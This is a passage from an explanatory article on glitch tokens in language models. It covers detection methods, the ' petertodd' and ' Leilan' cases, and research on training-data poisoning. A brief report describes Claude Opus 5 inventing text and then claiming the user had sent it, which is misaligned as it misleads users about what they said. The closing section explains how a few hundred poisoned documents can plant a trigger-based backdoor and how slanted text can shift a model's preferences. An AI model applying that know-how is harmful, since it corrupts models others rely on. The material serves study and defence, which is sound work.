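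The sampling step may explain some of the misses. Suppose a group of 100 tokens contains ten glitch tokens. A random sample of five includes none of them about 58% of the time, and GlitchHunter then discards all ten. GlitchHunter is best at finding dense groups of glitch tokens and will probably miss one surrounded by ordinary tokens. A username that picked up a distinct meaning from a few pages might well be missed for this reason.

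### GlitchMiner and uncertainty

GlitchMiner, a more recent method by Wu and colleagues, doesn't depend on where glitch tokens lie. As Miyashita describes it, the method searches for tokens that maximise the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are:

H = −[p(1) × log₂ p(1) + … + p(V) × log₂ p(V)]

In the earlier example with "mat", "dog" and "reception", the probabilities were about 88%, 12% and 0.2%, which gives an entropy of 0.55 bits. If all three were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. When a model has to repeat a familiar token, one continuation should be much more likely than the others, so the entropy should be low. High entropy suggests that the model has not identified the token.

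GlitchMiner uses gradients to avoid trying every token. The gradient of the entropy shows which small changes to an embedding would make the model more uncertain. Only the embeddings of actual tokens are valid inputs, so GlitchMiner uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try next.

A search for high-entropy predictions could miss tokens that a model confidently gets wrong. ChatGPT repeatedly replied "distribute" to " SolidGoldMagikarp", so its predictions may not have been very uncertain. An entropy search should be better at finding tokens that produce varying replies at temperature 0.

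### The "Secret Dictionary" method

The method in Miyashita's *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* never runs the model at all. It starts with the table of output vectors, W, which has one row per token, and applies a standard operation called singular value decomposition:

W = U × S × Vᵀ

This gives a set of perpendicular directions, sorted by how strongly the table as a whole extends along them. S contains the strength of each direction, and U contains how much of each direction each token has. The tokens with the highest values for a direction give a rough idea of what it represents. In gpt-oss-120b, the strongest direction corresponds to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and".

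To get the score mentioned in the last section, Miyashita adds up how far each token extends along all the directions, ignoring signs:

score(v) = S(1) × |U(v,1)| + S(2) × |U(v,2)| + …

A token that extends 3 along one direction and −4 along another gets a score of 7. The method flags every token whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average. For gpt-oss-120b, the cutoff was 4.07, and the method flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.9% of the vocabulary. It flagged 2.2% of the vocabulary for Gemma-2-2B and 3.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

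The results include some real glitch tokens, such as 植物百科通, a Chinese string about a plant encyclopaedia that users in East Asia had already reported. But if the scores followed a bell curve, the cutoff would flag about 2.3% of tokens even if they all worked perfectly. Many of Gemma's lowest-scoring tokens are single letters and control characters that look like duplicate entries, and some of Qwen's are common Thai words. Miyashita did not prompt the models with the flagged tokens or compare those tokens with existing lists, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

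The directions can also be ambiguous. The strongest ones in Gemma-2-2B belong to words with the long s, which looks like an f in old books. Miyashita concludes that the model trained on a great deal of old printed text, but Land and Bartolo found that many tokens with the long s were under-trained in the first generation of Gemma. Under-trained tokens tend to have similar output vectors, so a tight group of them could produce a strong direction even if the model trained on little text containing them.

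### The definition decides the count

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, applied the same three tasks, repetition, spelling and length, to every token in ten open models before testing a way to repair the failures. They also counted how many tokens failed under narrower definitions. The shares of the vocabulary for five of the models are:

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
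|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.38% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.50% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the last column amounts to 22,026 tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size. Counting only failures of the repetition test still gives 11,733 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, about 21 times Land and Bartolo's count.

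Some of this gap has little to do with under-training. A model receives each token as one vector, not as a string of letters, so it can handle a word well and still miscount its letters. Llama2-7B gave the length of "Bitmap" as 7, and that error was enough for Li and colleagues to class it as a glitch token. They also list GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur as a glitch, though safety training is a likelier cause than too little exposure to the word.

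Tang and colleagues argue that the length failures do not reflect a general weakness at counting, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task. This is a fair point, but long tokens are harder to count than short ones, however often a model has seen them. Tokens that failed only the length task made up 15% to 29% of the totals.

The repetition task is also stricter than it looks, because it gives the model one attempt and requires every byte to match, so a missing space at the start could count as a failure. Land and Bartolo use prompts that nearly force the model to write the token, and they count a failure only if the token's probability stays below 1%. A token like "bsite", which the model merely handles poorly in isolation, is likely to fail the repetition task but pass Land and Bartolo's test.

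The broad definition appears to capture more than under-trained tokens, and the strongest evidence is how often the tokens it covers appear in text that people actually use. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up over 2% of the text, on average, in three collections of instructions and chats totalling more than 700 million tokens. Tokens that are almost absent from training text should be much rarer than that in everyday writing. For example, one of Vicuna-13B's glitch tokens is "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", which the model spelled as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n".

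The broad count may still help someone who needs a reliable product. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models on more practical tasks: answering questions about a name, copying text and completing names in code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. This result means more if the models rarely fail the same tasks with ordinary tokens. Land and Bartolo's much lower counts are the better starting point for estimating how many tokens a model never trained on.

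### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Tang and colleagues found that current open models still mishandle many tokens. They tested ten models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, both from 2026. In one example, a model correctly linked "fort awesome" to an icon library for websites, but took the single token "fortawesome" for a game about building forts.

There is less evidence about closed models. Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one report for each. The evidence for GPT-5 is good because it comes from the translation tests with Chinese spam tokens discussed earlier.

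A user's bug report on OpenAI's developer forum describes an endless repetition loop in GPT-6. Models can fall into loops for several reasons, so a loop alone does not show that a rare token caused it, and the report is at most a lead for further testing.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes a different behaviour in Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's model from July 2026. Hruss, a LessWrong contributor, sent the model "see the below" and a dash, with nothing after them. Claude replied with long, strange passages that read like messages from other people. Hruss first thought that it was leaking other users' prompts, but then decided that it was acting like a base model and filling in the missing part of the prompt. When asked where the text had come from, Claude claimed that the user had sent it.

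None of the words in this prompt is rare. Other wordings had similar effects, with "see the math proof below" producing a proof and "see the story below" producing a story. This fits Hruss's explanation well, since the result depended on what seemed to be missing from the prompt.

Readers had mixed success reproducing the effect. One failed at first, but got it about 70% of the time after changing the form of the dash. Another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website but succeeded through its API. The effect seemed easiest to reproduce when the model did little or no reasoning before answering. Several people suspected that Anthropic had already blocked it for some accounts. Many of the published replies involved mental illness or attempts to manipulate an AI. One reader took this as a trace of safety training, but Hruss thought people were more likely to post such replies than, for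 example, recipes.

The symptoms resemble those of a glitch token. Claude produced unrelated text and then attributed its own words to the user, much as OpenAI's older models confused their output with the input in Land and Bartolo's password test. Changing how the tokenizer splits the text while keeping its meaning the same can help tell the two causes apart. Li and colleagues did this when they asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered sensibly when the prompt contained "The Nitrome", but wrote about curry when the space was removed and the name became a single token.

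## How a rare name acquires a meaning and a tone: " petertodd" and " Leilan"

Nothing a language model writes about " petertodd" is evidence about Peter Todd, the Bitcoin developer, or anyone else with that name. Watkins (2023) gives a similar warning in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*. GPT-3 had probably seen the username very few times, yet it often wrote about " petertodd" in the same dark tone, describing tyrants, demons and the end of the world.

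In January 2023, Watkins was asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat glitch tokens, one after another. When he added "immediately!" to the request for " petertodd", the model spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" with hyphens between the letters. According to Watkins (2024), in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, this happened in about half of the runs at temperature 0. In the others, the model produced a long row of n's. The same wording had no remarkable effect with the other glitch tokens.

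### Villains in 250 completions

A single output like this is easy to over-interpret, so Watkins also ran many prompts repeatedly, typically 250 times at a temperature of 0.7. The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When he asked "What can you tell me about the string", davinci-instruct-beta wrote about "nanometre", "neutrino", "minutemen" and other words with no common theme, though many began with n. When he asked "So what's the deal with", the most common substitutes were "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" and "neoliberalism".

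Spelling may partly explain the second list. It also includes "antidote", "antitrust", "Neanderthal" and "neologism", which have little in common except how they begin. If the token made words beginning with "anti-" more likely, that would produce some hostility, because most of those words are about opposing something.

Spelling cannot explain the next experiment. Watkins asked the model which character from a particular story or tradition was most closely related to " petertodd", and told it to give only one name. These were the leading answers in some of the runs, each with 250 completions:

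| Setting | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan 75, Judas Iscariot 22, the Devil 15 |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | Sauron 78, Gollum 71, the Balrog 20 |
| *Harry Potter* | Voldemort 89, Albus Dumbledore 25, Severus Snape 22 |
| *Star Wars* | Darth Sidious 93, Jar Jar Binks 40, Darth Vader 39 |
| *Doctor Who* | The Master 151, the Doctor 55, Daleks 17 |
| Greek mythology | Prometheus 60, Hades 13, Eris 12 |
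| Hindu deities | Shiva 58, Vishnu 48, Brahma 41 |

The Master is the Doctor's arch-enemy. In the Bible run, "Satan", "the Devil" and "Lucifer" together make up 101 of the 250 answers. Someone who could read the letters in " petertodd" would probably have said "Peter", but the apostle is not among the names Watkins lists, so the model seems to have answered from its associations with the token rather than its spelling.

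The pattern is weaker where a tradition has no single obvious villain. Prometheus stole fire to help humanity, and the three most common Hindu answers are three of the best-known gods.

Watkins's post does not give counts for a control name in these runs. Villains often have strange names, so a model might pick them for any string it doesn't recognise. If davinci-instruct-beta also answered "Satan" 20% of the time for " gmaxwell", the 30% for " petertodd" would be weak evidence of a link specific to that token. The villains recur across many settings, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise, but no one can say how much of it is specific to " petertodd".

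The tone also appears in the base model, davinci. Watkins asked it for stories about " petertodd" and various animals, and its stories included devils, mutilation and a dead swan that turned the water black. But when he gave it the opening "This is the tale of petertodd and" at temperature 0, it wrote that " petertodd" was saving the world. With the same opening, almost 20% of 250 stories by davinci-instruct-beta involved a quest to rule or destroy the world or the universe.

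The later model text-davinci-003 gave " petertodd" much milder associations. It matched the token with the biblical priest Melchizedek, the robot C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Shakespeare's magician Prospero. When Watkins asked the models to complete a sentence about the archetype that " petertodd" stood for, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta described an anti-hero, while text-davinci-003 described a hero.

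### Poems about " Leilan"

When asked for a poem about " petertodd", text-davinci-003 usually wrote about something else. Watkins wrote a conversation with a "very friendly" AI assistant whose reply began "Sure, here is a poem about", and let the model continue. Of 2,000 poems, 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", 488 mentioned " Pyrrha", 485 mentioned " Skydragon" and 168 mentioned " Tsukuyomi", with some mentioning more than one. Only twelve (0.6%) mentioned " petertodd", though Watkins's post gives the figure as 6%.

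" Leilan", " Skydragon" and Tsukuyomi come from the game Puzzle & Dragons, and Watkins later traced " Pyrrha" to the animated series *RWBY*. When he asked text-davinci-003 to write poems about made-up names, it wrote bland poems about those names, so it didn't change the subject just because a name was unfamiliar.

Watkins repeated the test more systematically in the last days before OpenAI withdrew GPT-3. He combined 96 ways of phrasing the request with 48 kinds of text, from psalms to knock-knock jokes, into 4,608 prompts. For each prompt, he recorded the five most likely next tokens and rescaled their scores to add up to 1. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" each averaged 0.22, and " Pyrrha" averaged 0.11. The results depended on the prompt. A request for a beautiful psalm typically led to " Leilan", while a warning to assist with evil plans led to Ultron, the robot villain from Marvel comics.

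Rare tokens' output vectors are crowded together, which may explain much of this, as well as the " newcom" replies. If several of these names have nearly equal scores, the context can decide which one the model writes.

Whatever the cause, the poems are poor evidence about the tone of " petertodd", because once the model has written "Sure, here is a poem about Leilan", the rest of the poem is about Leilan. This may also partly explain why text-davinci-003 seems so much milder than the older models.

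### References to AI

Watkins also thought that text-davinci-003 associated " petertodd" with powerful AI systems, and here he did use controls. One was "petertogg", a made-up name. The other was " gmaxwell", the glitch token from Greg Maxwell's username. The table shows how many completions mentioned AI:

| Prompt | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me something reassuring about … | about 15% | none | none |
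| What do you get when you cross … with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| What do you get if you allowed … to steer human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

In the last test, almost a quarter of the " petertodd" completions named Ultron, and none of the control completions did. With 250 completions per prompt, the sampling error on a figure of 35% is about 3 percentage points, so the differences are much too large to be random variation.

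The results are harder to generalise because Watkins chose the questions after AI had appeared in other outputs. A different set might have shown a smaller effect. The link with AI is also not unique to " petertodd". When he asked text-davinci-003 what kind of technology it associated with " Leilan", 62% of 250 answers mentioned AI, though a question about technology makes that answer more likely. davinci-instruct-beta mentioned AI or robotics in only 3.2% of its answers to the same question.

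### Hostile pages

The simplest explanation for the tone is that GPT-3 was trained on a few hostile pages containing the username. Bitcoin developers had bitter public disputes, and according to Maxwell, paid campaigns harassed him and Todd on Reddit. A few such pages could be enough, because a rare token's vectors depend almost entirely on the few passages where it appeared.

GPT-3's completions are good evidence that it learned something about the " petertodd" token from real text. Some of the " petertodd" poems were about cryptocurrency. In July 2023, Watkins asked for a tale about "reportprint" and " gmaxwell", a prompt that does not mention Bitcoin or Todd. The completion described two friends who worked on Bitcoin, then introduced " petertodd". It got details wrong, placing the friends' work in 2007, before Bitcoin existed, but it correctly connected " gmaxwell" with " petertodd". A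 model that had never seen either username in context would be very unlikely to guess that connection.

But the link to Bitcoin does not by itself explain why " petertodd" is treated as a villain. If harassment had caused the tone, " gmaxwell" should have it too, since the campaigns targeted both men. In Watkins's controls, " gmaxwell" produced references to cryptocurrency and technology, but Watkins counted only references to AI, and only in the milder model. His post reports no result for the obvious test, which was to ask davinci-instruct-beta for the Bible character closest to " gmaxwell".

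GPT-J has the same vocabulary but does not seem to have the same associations. Watkins looked up the tokens whose embeddings were closest to that of " petertodd" in GPT-J and found nothing sinister. This fits the explanation from hostile pages, because GPT-J trained on different text, but it fits a chance effect equally well, because GPT-J also started from different random values. It counts against one reader's prediction that every language model would have a token with this character. Watkins thinks that GPT-2 and GPT-J have too few layers to show the effect reliably. If he is right, the effect's absence from these models is only weak evidence.

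Watkins now suspects that ChatGPT's apparent patch in February 2023 was a switch to a model with a newer vocabulary, which splits " petertodd" into " pet", "erto" and "dd". After the change, ChatGPT wrote cheerful verse in praise of the Bitcoin developer. The earlier tone therefore probably came from the single token rather than the name, though the rest of the model may have changed at the same time.

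### An antagonist without a word

A commenter, Kulveit, suggested that the embedding of " petertodd" might work like the difference between two word vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction that makes other words more feminine but doesn't stand for any word itself.

Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, one for how much the word has to do with stories and one for how hostile it is. If "antagonist" is (5, 2) and "protagonist" is (5, −2), subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 4). The story component, which the words share, cancels out and only hostility remains. The difference is shorter than either word's vector, with a length of 4 compared with about 5.4. Its dot product is 12 with "tyrant" at (3, 3) and −12 with "hero" at (3, −3).

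Kulveit proposed that " petertodd" was mostly "antagonist minus protagonist", with some "technology minus person" and a little of whatever words beginning with n have in common. This would explain why the model produced villains, robots and words beginning with n, and why it wrote in a consistent tone even though it could not repeat the token. Watkins came to a similar view and cited an experiment in which Turner and colleagues added a single vector to GPT-2 XL's internal calculations. A vector made from the word "wedding" led the model to write about weddings in unrelated contexts, which showed that one vector can change what a model writes about.

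When Kulveit asked davinci-instruct-beta to translate " petertodd" into Czech, it gave the word for "enemy". Someone in the same discussion showed the model subtractions such as "bravery" = "soldier" − "coward" and asked for one that produced " petertodd". The answers included "dictator" − "president" and "antagonist" − "protagonist", but also "reference" − "word". These are further examples of the association, but they reveal nothing about the token's actual vector, and it was acknowledged in the discussion that they didn't prove anything.

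The hypothesis relies partly on the idea that unused tokens, like differences between words, lie near the centroid. Watkins tested what such a position means in GPT-J by replacing a token's embedding with vectors he chose and prompting the model to define the resulting artificial tokens. At temperature 0, GPT-J defined every one within 0.5 of the centroid as "a person who is not a member of a group". " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies well within that distance.

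That definition is a little sad but not really satanic, and it is the same for every vector in the region, so nearness to the centroid cannot explain why one token has a strong character and its neighbours don't. The direction of the vector would have to matter, and the hypothesis does not specify whether that direction came from the training text or the token's random starting values.

### Hashes and entropy

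Another reader noticed that " petertodd" appears online near cryptographic hashes, random-looking strings of digits and letters that a program computes from a file. Each character of a typical hash is one of 16 symbols, all about equally likely, so its entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and no model can predict it. The reader suggested that a model trained to reduce uncertainty might treat a token that signals completely unpredictable text as a kind of sinkhole.

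Watkins had found that GPT-3 often brought up entropy in connection with " petertodd". In one story the token was part of "a singularity of entropy", and in another output it was renamed "Entropy". Entropy in these outputs seems to mean disorder, which has little to do with the entropy of a random-looking hash. A model that saw the username before hashes would learn to predict digits and letters after it, but it wouldn't learn to write about disorder, let alone Satan, unless those pages also contained such words.

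One completion was of the expected kind. Given the prompt "abase" followed by the token, davinci-instruct-beta counted upwards in hexadecimal. But "abase" ends in "base", which alone may have suggested a number system. A fairer test would use "SmartyHeaderCode", another glitch token that appears directly before hashes in web code. If hashes produce the tone, that token should have it too.

### Instruction tuning

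Tuning probably didn't create the tone, since base davinci had it too. But tuning could have softened the tone in text-davinci-003, and Watkins explains the change from anti-hero to hero this way. Rewarding a model for being helpful and polite would plausibly make a villain more agreeable while leaving a kindly goddess like " Leilan" unchanged.

Comparing the three models doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, though, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a later base model than the original davinci. The two may have differed in their initial training as well as in their tuning. The older davinci-instruct-beta was also tuned to follow instructions but still produced the villains, so instruction tuning alone doesn't remove the tone.

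### Chance and selective reading

Some readers thought the outputs were random text from a model that had learned nothing about the token, and that people were finding meaning in them as they do in tarot cards. Watkins also wondered whether he was experiencing pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds.

The objection is strong for many of the most quoted outputs. Watkins collected a long list of sinister one-liners, and a reader recognised some of them, such as "doesn't sleep, it waits", as Chuck Norris jokes with the name changed. The menace in those lines comes from the joke format. In another experiment, Watkins found a completion that called " petertodd" a "self-modifying loop", added it to the prompt and generated more text. Unsurprisingly, the results were about malevolent machines.

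The Master came up 151 times in 250 completions, however anyone interprets it, so the objection fails for the counts. But the pattern could still be due to chance in the model's starting values. If the embedding of " petertodd" happened to point towards hostility and training barely moved it, the model would keep producing villains. More completions would give a more precise measure of this tendency but wouldn't help explain its cause, because they all come from a single training run.

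Watkins also picked " petertodd" from a large group because it was so striking. Suppose that each of the 133 or so "truly weird" tokens had a 2% chance of ending up with a vivid character by accident. The probability that at least one of them would is

1 − 0.98^133 ≈ 93%

The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows why one remarkable token is weak evidence that the training text made it remarkable.

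Hostile pages and an accidental direction seem the most plausible of these explanations, and they can be combined. GPT-3 may have learned from a few pages that the token was related to Bitcoin and conflict, and the token's starting values may have determined how that association appeared in a poem. Hashes explain less, and tuning mainly explains the differences between models.

### Where " Leilan" got her character

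" Leilan" is a useful comparison because more is known about where the name could have appeared in GPT-3's training data. In the game Puzzle & Dragons, Leilan is a winged woman with flaming swords, one of a set of characters modelled on the animals of Chinese constellations. Apart from the garbled game dumps in OpenAI's corpus, Watkins found two pieces of fan fiction from 2015 in which she and other characters fight Satan. The name also appears in Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria where people worshipped the Mesopotamian goddess Ishtar.

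Watkins ran the prompt "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times in each of three models. The table shows how many completions mentioned each theme:

| Theme | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| Motherhood | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| Fertility | 8% | 16% | 87% |
| Mesopotamia | 6% | 1% | 87% |
| War | 15% | 6% | 26% |
| The Moon | 3% | 10% | 8% |

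The word "goddess" fits both the game and the archaeology. The game's Leilan and her fire element don't suggest motherhood, which the model may have added because so many goddesses in its training text are mothers. The Mesopotamian connection is very strong in text-davinci-003 but nearly absent in davinci-instruct-beta, so Tell Leilan can't explain the character in all three models.

The prompt encourages answers about myths, and the post gives no counts for other names. The prompt also begins with the name, so unless Watkins typed a space first, the tokenizer would have split "Leilan" into ordinary pieces and the experiment would not have tested the glitch token.

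Better evidence comes from GPT-J's weights. After setting aside the glitch tokens that are close to everything, Watkins found that the nearest neighbour of " Leilan" was " Metatron". Metatron is an angel from Jewish tradition, a character in Puzzle & Dragons, and an ally of Leilan in the fan fiction. Starting values alone probably wouldn't put the two together. The embedding seems to have kept a trace of the pages where the name appeared, though Watkins had some freedom in deciding which neighbours to set aside.

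Base davinci also wrote different kinds of stories when given similar prompts about the two tokens. A story about " petertodd" and a duck usually ended badly, while one about " Leilan" and a duck was more likely to have a girl nurse the bird back to health. Watkins doesn't give counts for these stories, but if the contrast is real, not every rare token sounds sinister.

Watkins later generated more than 6,000 pages of interviews with " Leilan", in which GPT-4 asked the questions. These interviews are weak evidence about the token, because the opening text described Leilan as a being associated with lunar goddesses, compassion and the protection of children, a part any model could have played. He found that the character "noticeably disintegrated" when he ran the interviews on GPT-3.5 models with a different vocabulary, but those models differed in other ways too.

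When he prompted GPT-3 about both tokens together, it often described them as twin deities of light and darkness. A story about two unknown names needs some relationship between them, and opposition is an obvious choice. He would have had to run the same prompt with other pairs of glitch tokens to show that the model associated these two in particular with opposition.

### Rare names in general

Ordinary first names make larger samples possible. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, four early language models. They counted how often each name occurred in the models' training text, or in the closest available substitute. They then scored how pleasant each name was to the model:

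score = (average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words) / spread

Similarity is the cosine between the vectors, and the spread is the standard deviation of all the similarities. For names that mostly belong to Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans, the rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness was calculated using two lists of words. A positive correlation means rarer names were less pleasant.

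| Word list | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words of each kind | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
| 8 words of each kind | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |

The effect in BERT is large with one list and disappears with the other. GPT-2, the closest of the four models to GPT-3, shows no effect with either list. These results do not support a general rule that rare names acquire a negative tone.

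A second, more consistent finding was that rare names' vectors changed less from one context to another in all four models. Wolfe and Caliskan tested this by taking 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor", putting each of the other names in its place, and measuring how similar each name's vectors were across the sentences. In GPT-2, the correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors was between −0.63 and −0.70, depending on the layer. If the same holds for much rarer tokens, it would help explain how " petertodd" could bring the same gloom to a poem, a folktale and a question about the Bible.

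Rare names are also more likely to consist of several tokens, and such names had more similar vectors on average, so rarity may not be the only cause. For the same reason, the result doesn't transfer directly to " petertodd", which is one token. The names are also far more common than glitch tokens. Even in the rarest group, Hispanic women's names, the median name occurred 679 times in OpenWebText.

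Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted the rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts in which the names appeared in training. They based this conclusion on a comparison between each name's starting vector and its vectors in later layers. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reports a bug in this comparison and finds no significant correlation with frequency after correcting it. The finding that rare names stay steady across contexts is unaffected, but the comparison no longer supports overfitting as the cause.

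A name can also score as unpleasant simply because it's rare, since word embeddings tend to group rare words with negative words and frequent words with positive ones. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, compared social media text from different parts of the United States. Where the embeddings linked Black names with unpleasant words, surveys also tended to show more anti-Black bias. But the frequency of Black names relative to White names in the text explained every one of these correlations.

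A bias of this kind could make models portray " petertodd" more negatively than the pages containing the name would justify. It can't be the main explanation, because " Leilan" is also rare and models portray it as a loving goddess.

Other studies show that the choice of text matters. Wolfe and Caliskan cite an experiment by Brunet and colleagues with GloVe, an older word-embedding method, in which leaving out part of the corpus affected rare words the most. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found in *You are grounded!* that swapping one name for another could change a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions, and that more training on different text might reduce the problem.

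### Experiments that could settle it

OpenAI withdrew all GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, and davinci-instruct-beta had already changed. In early 2023 it insulted Watkins every time he asked it to repeat "?????-?????-", but by the end of the year it repeated the string correctly about 97% of the time. Any decisive experiment therefore needs an open model whose training text is also available.

The most direct one is to train a small model several times, with a username that occurs only on a few chosen pages. The explanations predict different results:

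| Explanation | Same text, new random start | Hostile pages removed | Name appears only beside hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages | Tone stays | Tone disappears | No hostile tone |
| Accidental direction | Tone changes | No consistent effect | Tone varies between runs |
| Hashes | Tone stays | Tone stays | Hostile tone |

Each version needs several runs, since a single run can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the starting values. The experiment should also include many usernames, so that no one can pick out the most dramatic case afterwards.

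A less expensive study could use an existing model, such as OLMo, whose developers have counts of how often each token occurred in training. Researchers could select a few hundred rare tokens and find all the pages that contain them. One group of people would rate the tone of the pages, and another group, who had not seen the pages, would rate the tone of what the model writes about the tokens. If the two sets of ratings agreed much better than they do when shuffled among the tokens, the pages would be the likely source of the model's tone. The researchers would have to fix the prompts in advance and include made-up names as controls.

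Researchers could test Kulveit's hypothesis in an open model by replacing a token's embedding with the centroid, with random vectors of the same length, or with "antagonist minus protagonist", and asking the same questions about Bible characters each time. If many of the random vectors also produced villains, the character of " petertodd" would need no special explanation. Researchers could also measure the effect of tuning by asking the base and tuned versions of one model the same questions, which would avoid the confusion between davinci and text-davinci-003.

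## Experiments that change the tone or quality of the training text

Researchers have run several experiments that change the tone or quality of training text, though with invented phrases, company names or whole subjects instead of rare usernames. They trained models in the same way on texts that differed in a chosen respect, so a difference between the models is much easier to attribute to the text than anything GPT-3 wrote about " petertodd".

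### How many pages it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to attach a behaviour to a phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 extra documents into the ordinary training text. Each extra document contained a chosen phrase, called a trigger, followed by gibberish. The researchers then checked whether the trigger made the finished models write gibberish too. Security researchers call this kind of attack poisoning.

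The team measured perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The team trained 72 models, with three random starts for each setting, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

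Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, using a phrase that made the open model Pythia switch from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the text. Earlier work had described poisoning as a share of the corpus, which made large models look safer than they are. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger did not cause the switch.

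One reason may be that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Another is probably that ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on that text does little to change what the model writes after the trigger.

These results put a rough limit on accidental drift but do not measure it. All 250 documents trained the model towards exactly the same behaviour. Ordinary pages about a person vary and sometimes contradict each other, so 250 of them would probably have a weaker effect. The limit is loose, though, because the experiments counted only a complete collapse into gibberish as success. A slight change of tone may take far fewer pages, especially for a name with its own token and few other uses. Document counts also understate repetition, since a single leaderboard can contain the same username hundreds of times.

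An experiment cited by Souly and colleagues is closer to sentiment drift. In it, Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 examples to give arbitrary words and phrases a negative tone in the language model T5. They added these examples during instruction tuning, which uses much less text than the original training, so the number doesn't directly apply to scraped pages.

### Slanted text about companies

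Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether slanted text could change a model's preference between two companies. For each of three pairs, including Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that favoured one company. They put 40 in the training text and kept 20 for testing. The test measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a favourable text than to the same text with the company names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

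The columns show how much of the training text was slanted:

| Parameters | None | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |

The amount of slanted text explains the results much better than its share of the training data, which fits the finding of Souly and colleagues. The larger models seem much easier to influence at the lowest rate, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share gave larger models more slanted tokens. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on roughly 260,000 and 284,000 slanted tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much slanted text, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

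Boeing and Pfizer are common names with plenty of other text about them, so this kind of drift isn't limited to rare strings. But the experiment used only 40 texts per pair and repeated them many times. A real corpus with the same number of hostile tokens would usually contain more varied opinions.

Damage to a model's performance in general is a different matter, and researchers usually relate it to the share of bad text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures it as

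Δ = (perplexity after training with corrupted text / perplexity after clean training) − 1

on ordinary text. If perplexity is 22 instead of 20, Δ is 0.1. The paper relates Δ to the corrupted share through an exponent that depends on the model's size and how long it has trained, so no single percentage marks the point where harm begins.

### Junk posts from Twitter

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial social media posts make models worse at unrelated tasks. They took four finished models with up to 8 billion parameters and trained one copy of each further on junk Twitter posts and another on control Twitter posts, using the same number of tokens. They then briefly tuned both copies to follow instructions again.

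The study used two definitions of junk. Under the first, junk posts were short and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined, while control posts were long and had none. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they had superficial content or an attention-seeking style. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

These are results for Llama 3 8B with the engagement definition:

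| Test, scored from 0 to 100 | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
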